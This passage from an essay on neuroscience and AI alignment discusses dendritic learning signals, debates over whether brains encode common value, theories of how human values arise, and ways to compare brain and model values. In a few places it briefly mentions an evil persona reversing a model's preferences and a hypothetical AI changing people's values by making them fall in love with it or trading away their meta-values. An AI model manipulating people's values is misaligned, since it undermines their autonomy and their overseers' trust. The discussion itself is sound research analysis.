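Each group has four neurons, so one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron raises this difference by 1/4, and one extra unit in a P− neuron lowers it by 1/4. Error signals tailored to each neuron should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups, while a single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have the same sign in both.

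Harnett's group looked for the signal in the far ends of the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, and compared activity there with activity near the cell body. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in P+ neurons and relatively weak in P− neurons, and this reversed when it was turning away. All six mice showed this relationship. In other mice, the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that dampen the dendrites, which eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning.

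These results make it more plausible that the mathematics of training artificial networks applies to brains, which Baker's plan requires. They do not show that brains use backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in artificial networks. The signals reflected whether the error was rising or falling, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. As Francioni and colleagues acknowledge, the results could also fit target propagation, in which neurons receive targets for their activity. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) used a related rule to train an artificial network whose neurons had separate dendrites, which shows that such a rule can work under biological constraints.

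It is also unclear whether the dendritic signals change the connections or only adjust activity from moment to moment. The inhibition made neurons less active overall, which might by itself have hindered learning, although the researchers recalibrated the task to allow for this. The researchers also set the target themselves, whereas outside the laboratory something in the brain has to determine what counts as an error.

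### Whether brains compute a common value

A brain could choose between a meal and a nap by giving each a number on a single scale and picking the higher one. If brains do this, researchers might be able to read a person's ranking of outcomes directly. Some evidence suggests that brains do work this way. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that neurons in a region above the eyes encode the subjective value of goods that an animal is offered or chooses.

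In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Chandra Sripada (2026) argues that the brain values different things on a common scale. In brain scans, activity in two regions increases with the value of many different things, including money, food and attractive faces, and predicts how people trade them off. Sripada also argues that a common scale is an efficient way to store such trade-offs. Comparing 100 goods pair by pair would take 4,950 rules, but a common scale needs only 100 numbers. If one food stopped being nourishing, the brain would have to change only one number.

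Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brains may be able to calculate values, but doubt that they usually do. A person looking for an apartment might compare prices first and consider size only if the prices are close. Bees choose a nest site without any bee working out its total value. Each scout checks three or four of about 20 relevant features, and the sites then compete for supporters. An observer could still find signals in the swarm that correlate with a site's quality. Hayden and Niv argue that brain signals might similarly correlate with value, because attention and planned movements also influence choice.

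Hayden and Niv also point to an early experiment in which neurons responded weakly to an option when a better one was available, and strongly when the alternative was worse. If the neurons encoded value on a fixed scale, their response to the option should have stayed the same. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the neurons encode a preference between the available options, though the neurons may instead be adjusting their limited range to the choices on offer.

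Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains learn policies directly. If four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a policy learner might end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would always get the most juice, but nobody could work out from its weights how much each action earns. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought rewards, and separately between two that sometimes brought punishments. When later offered a choice between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. That would be strange if they had learned what each option was worth, but it makes sense if they had learned only which option to prefer in each pair.

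Sripada replies that a policy learner still needs a common currency while it is learning. Such a learner makes an action more or less likely according to the total reward that followed, and this total has to combine food, safety and everything else the learner cares about. This is a good reply, but it covers only the learning period. If an adult brain keeps only the policy, it may no longer contain a common value to measure. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* goes further and argues that there is no universal scale, because people compare options only in relation to their present goals, motivations or states.

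Hayden and Niv propose a test that could help settle the dispute. Experimenters would show an animal two symbols it has never seen together, each signalling 0.1 millilitres of juice, and then a single symbol signalling 0.2 millilitres. Neurons that encode value on a common scale should respond similarly to both. When Hayden and Niv wrote, they knew of nobody who had run this test. Such neurons should also respond the same way when experimenters make an option more popular without changing its reward, for instance by showing it more often.

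### What reward corresponds to in a person

Even if brains learn from reward, it isn't obvious what counts as reward in people. The simplest answer, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, is that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. This fits the example of the mouse and its cheese. But it implies that people pursue science or love only as a means to such signals, and that the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Another answer is that reward consists of achieving one's goals, such as the well-being of one's children. De Font-Reaulx objects that people acquire these goals by learning, which would already have required some reward.

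He proposes that reward signals are evidence about what we are trying to achieve, which he calls basic value. The brain uses them much as it uses the image on the retina to judge how far away an object is. The judgment is about the object, not the image. Other evidence can also change what we want. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though she has not yet received any reward or punishment.

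This account is compatible with learning from prediction errors. Under simplifying assumptions, such learning still reaches the right estimates if the signals are correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Here o is the reward signal after action a leads from state s to state s′, and u is the basic value of that step. Learning can fail if the signals are systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx describes someone whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signals respond to sugar.

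The same could be true of the smoker, if nicotine gives her misleading evidence about what is good for her. But perhaps her basic value is pleasure and the evidence is accurate. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, but this definition doesn't give us a way to measure it separately from the signals. If Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, we could not tell from her behaviour alone which description is right.

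In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that biology or a designer has to fix an agent's reward function in advance, because the agent can't learn the standard of success that learning depends on. He allows that innate rewards can become attached to new things. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan's attachment grows out of innate responses to displays of athleticism and to time spent with his father and friends, and afterwards the team itself triggers reward signals.

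### Where human values come from

No gene could specify a circuit that detects the Detroit Lions. In support of shard theory, Turner makes a similar argument about the fear of death. Each brain learns the concept of death from experience, probably in different neurons from other brains, so the genome can't specify a circuit that recognises thoughts of death and makes a person afraid. Turner concludes that genes can provide only fairly simple rewards and reflexes, and that more complex values must be learned.

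Byrnes agrees that the innate part of the brain can't understand learned concepts, but he proposes a way to connect the two. As Asterisk explains, he thinks the learning part contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. For example, a baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, such as being tickled. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of activity come before laughter, wherever in the brain they occur. As the child's concepts become more abstract, a joke can come to trigger the same innate reaction.

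Some findings support this picture. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes locates the innate steering system. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. These findings suggest that animals have many specialised training signals, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist. According to Asterisk, Byrnes has not fully worked out how particular social instincts operate.

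Beren Millidge, who researches both neuroscience and AI, gives language a larger role. In *Computational anatomy of human values*, he argues that what people usually call values, such as fairness, are largely linguistic concepts. People learn them mostly from the language and culture around them, and the concepts come to motivate people through associations with other concepts and with good or bad feelings. Innate rewards would then explain why a child wants food but explain little about what she considers a fair share. Millidge's view also helps explain how a language model could learn human values from text without innate rewards like ours, though a model that understands a value won't necessarily act on it.

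### Evidence that would separate these theories

Byrnes, Turner and Millidge disagree about whether deriving a person's values would mainly require knowing the design of her innate circuits, the history of what rewarded her, or the language she grew up with.

The role of language may be the easiest to test. Some deaf children grow up with no one to teach them a sign language. If they develop a recognisable sense of fairness or loyalty anyway, those values can't depend mainly on words. If such values appear only after they learn a language, Millidge's account becomes more plausible. These children also miss much of ordinary social life, which could confound the results. Researchers could reduce this problem by following children who learn to sign at different ages but have similar family lives.

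Byrnes's theory is harder to separate from shard theory, since both combine innate rewards with learning. One difference is how many specialised innate signals they require. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive animals to seek company. Experimenters could silence such a circuit while a mouse grows up and then restore it. If the adult lacks a particular social preference but otherwise learns normally, that preference probably depends on the specialised signal. If the preference develops anyway, simpler rewards may be enough.

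Even a positive result would be compatible with shard theory, because removing a reward changes what the animal's experience reinforces. A more decisive test would be to look in the brain for Thought Assessors, which Byrnes expects to find mainly in an extended region of the striatum. Each should learn to predict a different innate reaction, and blocking one during learning should prevent new concepts from triggering that reaction while leaving the reflex intact. For example, a rat might still respond to being tickled but never learn to respond to the hand that usually tickles it.

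Finally, researchers could raise genetically identical animals in the same conditions and vary only a few early rewards. In Liebana and colleagues' experiment, early luck seemed to influence which strategy a mouse used to get water. If early luck also influenced what animals worked for as adults, we could not derive their values from their genes and general surroundings alone. We would also need to know the order of particular events in their lives, which is mostly lost for humans.

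## Comparing the values of a brain and a neural network

Baker's theorem would limit d, the distance between Alice's value system and Bob's. To measure that distance between a person and a network, we have to decide whether to compare their choices, their internal representations, how their learning progressed, or the format in which each stores its values. A person and a network can be close in one respect and far apart in another.

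### Choices

Choices are the easiest to compare, because we can ask a person and a model the same questions and count how often their answers match. In the experiments on framed purchases, which did something like this, language models responded to framing in some of the ways people do.

Two systems that agree on every question we ask may disagree on the next one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if we asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because the diary contains far less information than her brain. The report calls such a model a simulation because it matches only the outputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen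 level of detail.

The same problem arises with values. The diary might record every promise its author kept, but not why she kept them. A model trained on it would keep promises in familiar situations, but we could not tell from the diary what the model would do if breaking a promise had no consequences.

### Representations

We can compare a brain with a neural network by testing whether both treat the same items as similar, even though we can't match their neurons and units one by one. The usual method is to make a table for each system, scoring how differently it treats each pair of items, and then correlate the two tables. For people, the scores can come from their ratings or from how much their brain activity differs between two items. For a network, they can come from its answers or its internal activations.

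Here are three actions, with made-up ratings from 0 (identical) to 10 (completely different):

| Pair of actions | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stealing candy, lying to a friend | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Lying to a friend, returning a lost wallet | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Stealing candy, returning a lost wallet | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the numbers in each column. With n pairs, it is

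ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The person and Model A rank the pairs in the same order, so ρ is 1. Model B's ranks are 2, 3 and 1, compared with the person's 1, 2 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, which gives ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Model B seems to sort actions by whether they involve property, while the person sorts them by whether they are wrong.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this kind of similarity helps a system learn what people value. They collected moral ratings of 50 actions and people's judgments of how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarity tables for these actions from 16 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models. A simple learning program then used one of these tables to learn the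 moral ratings of 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action and received that action's rating with some noise added. It could change its estimates of how good the actions were, but not the table. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

The program made better choices the more closely its table resembled the human one, both while it was learning and on the new actions. It also chose fewer actions that people considered immoral. Wynn and colleagues found much the same for ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where a human-like table made no significant difference on new actions. In a control experiment where the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, the human table was not the best. In simulations, the program did worse with a badly corrupted table than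 with no table.

We can see why similarity matters from a simplified case that they work out. Suppose the learner knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, measured from a neutral point, and has to predict the rating of a third. Its prediction is

prediction = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

where c_old is the similarity between the two known actions and c_new is the similarity of each to the new one. If both known actions are rated −40, c_old is 0.6 and c_new is 0.8, the learner predicts −40 for the new action too. A learner that underestimates c_new by 0.3 predicts −25, so it sees the new action as much less bad. Underestimating c_old by 0.3 gives −49, a smaller error. In the experiments with human ratings, mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones also did more damage than mistakes about the old ones.

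The formula also shows why two learners can have similar representations but opposite preferences. If we reverse the signs of y₁ and y₂, the prediction changes sign, but the similarities stay the same. A program whose table of similarities matched a human's perfectly would learn to choose the worst actions just as quickly if we rewarded it for them. Similarly, a bully and a good friend may agree closely about which remarks hurt. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

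The study is an early, small-scale demonstration, since its newest model was GPT-4o and all the actions concerned justice. Gilg and colleagues later found that an evil persona reversed how Gemma's preference vector ranked harmless and harmful tasks, which suggests that larger models may also separate what they represent from what they prefer. A comparison of representations would therefore have to include the step from representing an action to choosing it.

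### The brain's objectives

If we knew what objective a brain's learning optimizes, we might be able to train a network on the same objective. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider several ways to identify it in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer.

Researchers could train networks on different objectives and see which one develops representations most like the brain's. This has worked well for showing which broad families of models resemble the brain, but less well for identifying a specific objective. Mineault and colleagues cite a study that compared a model trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. The two models predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. Scores on Brain-Score, which ranks vision models by how well they match brain data, had also barely improved in six years.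 Mineault and colleagues attribute this to models that are too similar, tests that don't distinguish well between them, and noisy scores, and conclude that such comparisons can't yet identify the brain's objectives.

They also suggest working backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error δ, we can rearrange its definition to find the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

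In the example of the mouse that heard a sound before getting cheese, the sound had a value of 0.75 on the third trial, and the error when the cheese came was 0.25. Nothing of value followed the cheese, so r = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is correct. This calculation requires both δ and V. Once the mouse has finished learning, the error is 0.9 at the sound and 0 at the cheese, so an observer who recorded only δ might conclude that the mouse wanted the sound. The error δ is the true reward plus a potential shaping term, with V as the potential Φ. If V has stopped changing and we know γ, we could therefore work out from a record of errors which policy is best for the mouse, but not what it finds rewarding.

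Real rewards are also more complicated than cheese. Mineault and colleagues note that rewards have many components, change over a lifetime, and depend on the body's needs. Water, for example, is rewarding only until the animal has drunk enough. An experimenter would also have to know which dopamine signals to use, because more recent experiments found that some barely respond to reward.

Other proposals in the roadmap are to trace the circuits that feed into dopamine neurons, combine inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, and study drives that many species share. Songbirds are the most encouraging case, because their dopamine response to a well-matched note shows how a brain can turn something learned from another animal into a standard for its own behaviour.

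Developers could also fine-tune models directly on brain data, without first inferring an objective. Speech models fine-tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories became better at tasks that depend on meaning. But fine-tuning language models on scans of people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because there was too little data. Brain data would also need to offer something that asking people doesn't. The roadmap cites an estimate that many kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10 bits of information per second, while the best result it lists for decoding text from functional MRI is about 7. Scans would be most useful where people can't explain their decisions or won't do so honestly.

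The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to build a larger dataset, with about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, and train an AI model on it. That is about 140 hours per person, in line with the roadmap's advice to record a few people for tens or hundreds of hours. The recordings could provide much better tables of dissimilarities, and they would be more informative about values if the volunteers spent some of those hours making choices that mattered to them.

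### Whether a brain could have a learning coefficient

We could also compare how two learners acquired their dispositions. The simulated mouse in the grid and the real mice that turned a wheel both learned in stages. If both had a local learning coefficient, λ, we could compare the complexity of what they learned at each stage. Nobody has defined λ for a brain, and it is not obvious how to.

In the standard setting described in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), a fixed source produces independent examples, and a model with adjustable parameters learns to predict them. A brain's parameters would presumably include the strengths of its connections, of which the human cortex has around 100 trillion. Learning may also change how easily individual neurons fire. It creates and removes connections too, whereas the theory assumes a fixed list of parameters. The theory also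 requires smooth functions, but a neuron either fires or doesn't, so researchers would probably have to work with average firing rates.

The loss is harder to choose. A network's designers specify its loss, but we would have to choose one for the brain, and λ depends on that choice. For example, connections in a musician's brain that serve only speech would contribute to λ if we scored the brain on speech. If we scored it on predicting melodies, they would add nothing, because they could vary freely without raising the loss. For questions about values, the natural choice is regret, as in Elliott and colleagues' work, but calculating regret requires the reward function, which is what the roadmap aims to infer.

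A person's life also isn't a series of independent examples from a fixed source, because what she experiences at 30 depends on what she chose at 20. Elliott and colleagues allow the learner's choices to affect its data, but their agent starts over in each episode. It is also unclear what counts as one example. A year contains 365 days, or about 21 million waking seconds. The penalty on complexity in the free energy formula is λ log n, and log n is 5.9 if we count days and 16.9 if we count seconds. The seconds of one afternoon are far from independent, so the right value of n is probably somewhere in between, but the theory doesn't specify it.

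Finally, as Wang and Murfet note, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a brain that is still learning is unlikely to be at one. Even if the estimator still worked, as it does for networks in training, it would require changing the parameters thousands of times, which nobody can do to a living brain. Exact calculation won't help much either, since *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits on λ for artificial networks with three layers. To measure λ for a brain, we would need a working copy of it in software.

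### What brain maps and emulations can supply

The first requirement for such a copy is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections. In September 2026, Google and its collaborators released the largest so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and that checking a map of this kind takes people years. It also says that a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain is not yet possible. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on young zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons take more work because they are larger and more intricate.

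A connectome also leaves out much of what λ depends on. Most current maps show which neurons connect but lack the molecular detail needed to determine how strong the connections are. Recordings of activity can help, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different parameter settings often fit the same recordings. Some of those settings may be equivalent in every situation, as SLT leads us to expect. Others will match the recordings but behave differently in other situations, and to tell them apart researchers have to stimulate or silence neurons and observe the effects.

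The map also shows only one moment, because researchers have to slice up the brain to make it. They could map animals of different ages to learn how a typical brain develops, but they can't follow one animal's connections through its life this way. Work on the elephantnose fish comes closest to providing the evidence needed for a theory of learning. Researchers combined a map of part of its hindbrain with other evidence to explain how the circuit learns to predict what the fish senses. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers sensory prediction, which is very different from preferences.

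Existing emulations mostly don't learn. In March 2026, Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a simulated fly that walks towards food, cleans itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model based on a fly's connectome, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, controls the body through a small number of output neurons. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those neurons' signals into steps. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. We could not estimate λ for such a model without first inventing a loss for it.

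The fly's lifelike behaviour is also only weak evidence that the model of its brain is right. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded by connecting a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that, after training, the worm brain could control the fly body too.

For now, researchers could more easily estimate λ for a small network that learns as an animal does, such as the one Liebana and colleagues fitted to their mice. The estimate would describe the mouse only to the extent that the network's internal workings resemble the mouse's.

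### Value formats

Baker thinks that two systems can make the same choices throughout training and still hold their values in different formats, and that this difference may matter later. In the dialogue, kave and Baker discuss an imaginary case in which humans explicitly maximise expected utility and AI models rely on bundles of habits, each triggered by certain contexts. A model trained to serve one person would learn habits that approximate her utility function. As long as her view of the world stayed the same, we might never notice the difference.

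Baker's example is someone who cares about souls and then discovers that they don't exist. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a change in basic concepts an ontology shift. Suppose she wants only to save souls and has spent her life comforting the dying for this reason. After the discovery, comforting them is worth nothing to her because it saves no souls. But she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that our world is a simulation inside a larger world where souls are real. Trying to break out is now worth slightly more to her than anything else she could do, so she devotes herself to it. The model's habits never depended on souls, so the sight of a dying person still triggers comforting. The model may rate her attempt to break out as a waste of resources that could make the people in front of it smile.

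Many readers will prefer the model's reaction to hers. Baker claims only that the two now want different things, although nothing in their earlier behaviour revealed the difference. The case is artificial, and she and the model might well have reacted the other way round. People who lose their religion often go on caring for the sick, which suggests that human values include many habits. Baker says that people seem to cope when their concepts change, and he worries more about what happens when a system revises its own values.

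A person needs a reason to change one of her values deliberately, and that reason has to come from something else she values. Baker calls the values that guide such changes meta-values. Two systems with different meta-values could value honesty and kindness equally and still reach different conclusions when they reflect on white lies. A system that tends to settle conflicts between its values in favour of the one that is simpler to state might give up white lies, while a system that tends to favour the one other people share might come to approve of them.

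kave doubted that meta-values govern much of how people change, since a lot of it just happens to them. Baker replied that this makes meta-values more important. Someone who knew that falling in love with a Nazi would turn him into one would probably try to avoid it, and we would similarly want protection against an AI that changed our values by making us fall in love with it. kave also pointed out that an AI with all of our meta-values and a few extra ones might trade ours away. Baker expects meta-values to turn out to be ordinary values applied to oneself, in which case copying a person's values in the right format would copy these too. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

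Nobody has compared value formats directly either. We would need to find out whether each system stores something like a ranking of outcomes, a set of triggers, or a mixture. The juice experiment that Hayden and Niv proposed would be a start for brains. For networks, experimenters could build both formats by training one language model to reason from a stated goal and another only to copy the resulting actions. After checking that the two behave alike, they could fine-tune both on documents stating that the object of the goal does not exist. If the models still behaved alike, Baker's concern about formats would look less urgent. kave suggested that there may be ways to make an AI's behaviour robust without matching formats, and Baker agreed.

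### Whether the brain makes alignment a technical problem

Baker has also argued that neuroscience can turn value alignment into a technical problem. The human brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers can study it and test predictions about it with little need for philosophy. He hopes that brains contain fairly distinct mechanisms for generating values that we could understand without understanding the rest of the brain. If they don't, he expects alignment to be much harder by any method, because a system that leaves out part of the brain may leave out something that human morality needs.

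One critic compared human morality to a puddle, which fits its hole perfectly because the hole shaped it. Social pressure and biological limits shape our moral reasoning throughout our lives, so it might no longer fit if we moved it into a brain hundreds of times larger. Baker answered that most people would still not kill their friends and family for something meaningless. He thinks researchers need to discover which conditions determine a person's values, and that this is a technical question, though a hard one.

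His answer deals with the most extreme cases, but smaller changes are more likely. A man may be honest partly because his neighbours would find out if he weren't. An experiment could in principle show how his honesty depends on being observed, but not whether an AI should copy the way he behaves in his village or the way he would behave with nobody watching. Researchers would have to settle this before measuring how far an AI's values are from his, because the distance depends on which version of him they use.

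Another critic argued that researchers have to decide what counts as a value before they can find values in a brain. This may be unnecessary if values stand out when we examine the brain's circuits. Baker recommended starting from high-level theories of what the brain does, and said the answer has to work only for human brains and machine-learning systems, not for every possible mind. The critic replied that this was much the same as solving the conceptual problem of what counts as a value. He preferred to find value-like structures in AI models and steer them according to people's preferences. Baker thought this would work if alignment was fairly easy, but that otherwise a model might have no setting that corresponded to human values.

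The critic seems right that the conceptual problem remains, since we could understand the smoker's brain completely and still not know whether to count her craving among her values. Baker's approach still has an advantage, because we can use data about brains to show that a proposed definition is useless, for instance if nothing it picks out predicts what people do.

Even with a good definition, someone has to choose whose brain to use. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and that choosing an exemplary person such as Gandhi raises philosophical questions. They would copy only beneficial traits, such as the ability to cooperate. One of them concedes in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* that many of the relevant abilities are poorly understood. Selecting the beneficial ones also requires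 a moral judgment that can't come from brain data alone.

Averaging over many people doesn't avoid the choice. For their ten kinds of judgment, Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States. If ten people rated an action 10 out of 100 and ten rated it 90, the average would be 50, which none of them gave. Choosing one person raises a similar problem because her rewards and values change as she gets older. A network trained to match her at 20 might match her poorly at 60, and she might disagree with her younger self about which of them it should have copied.
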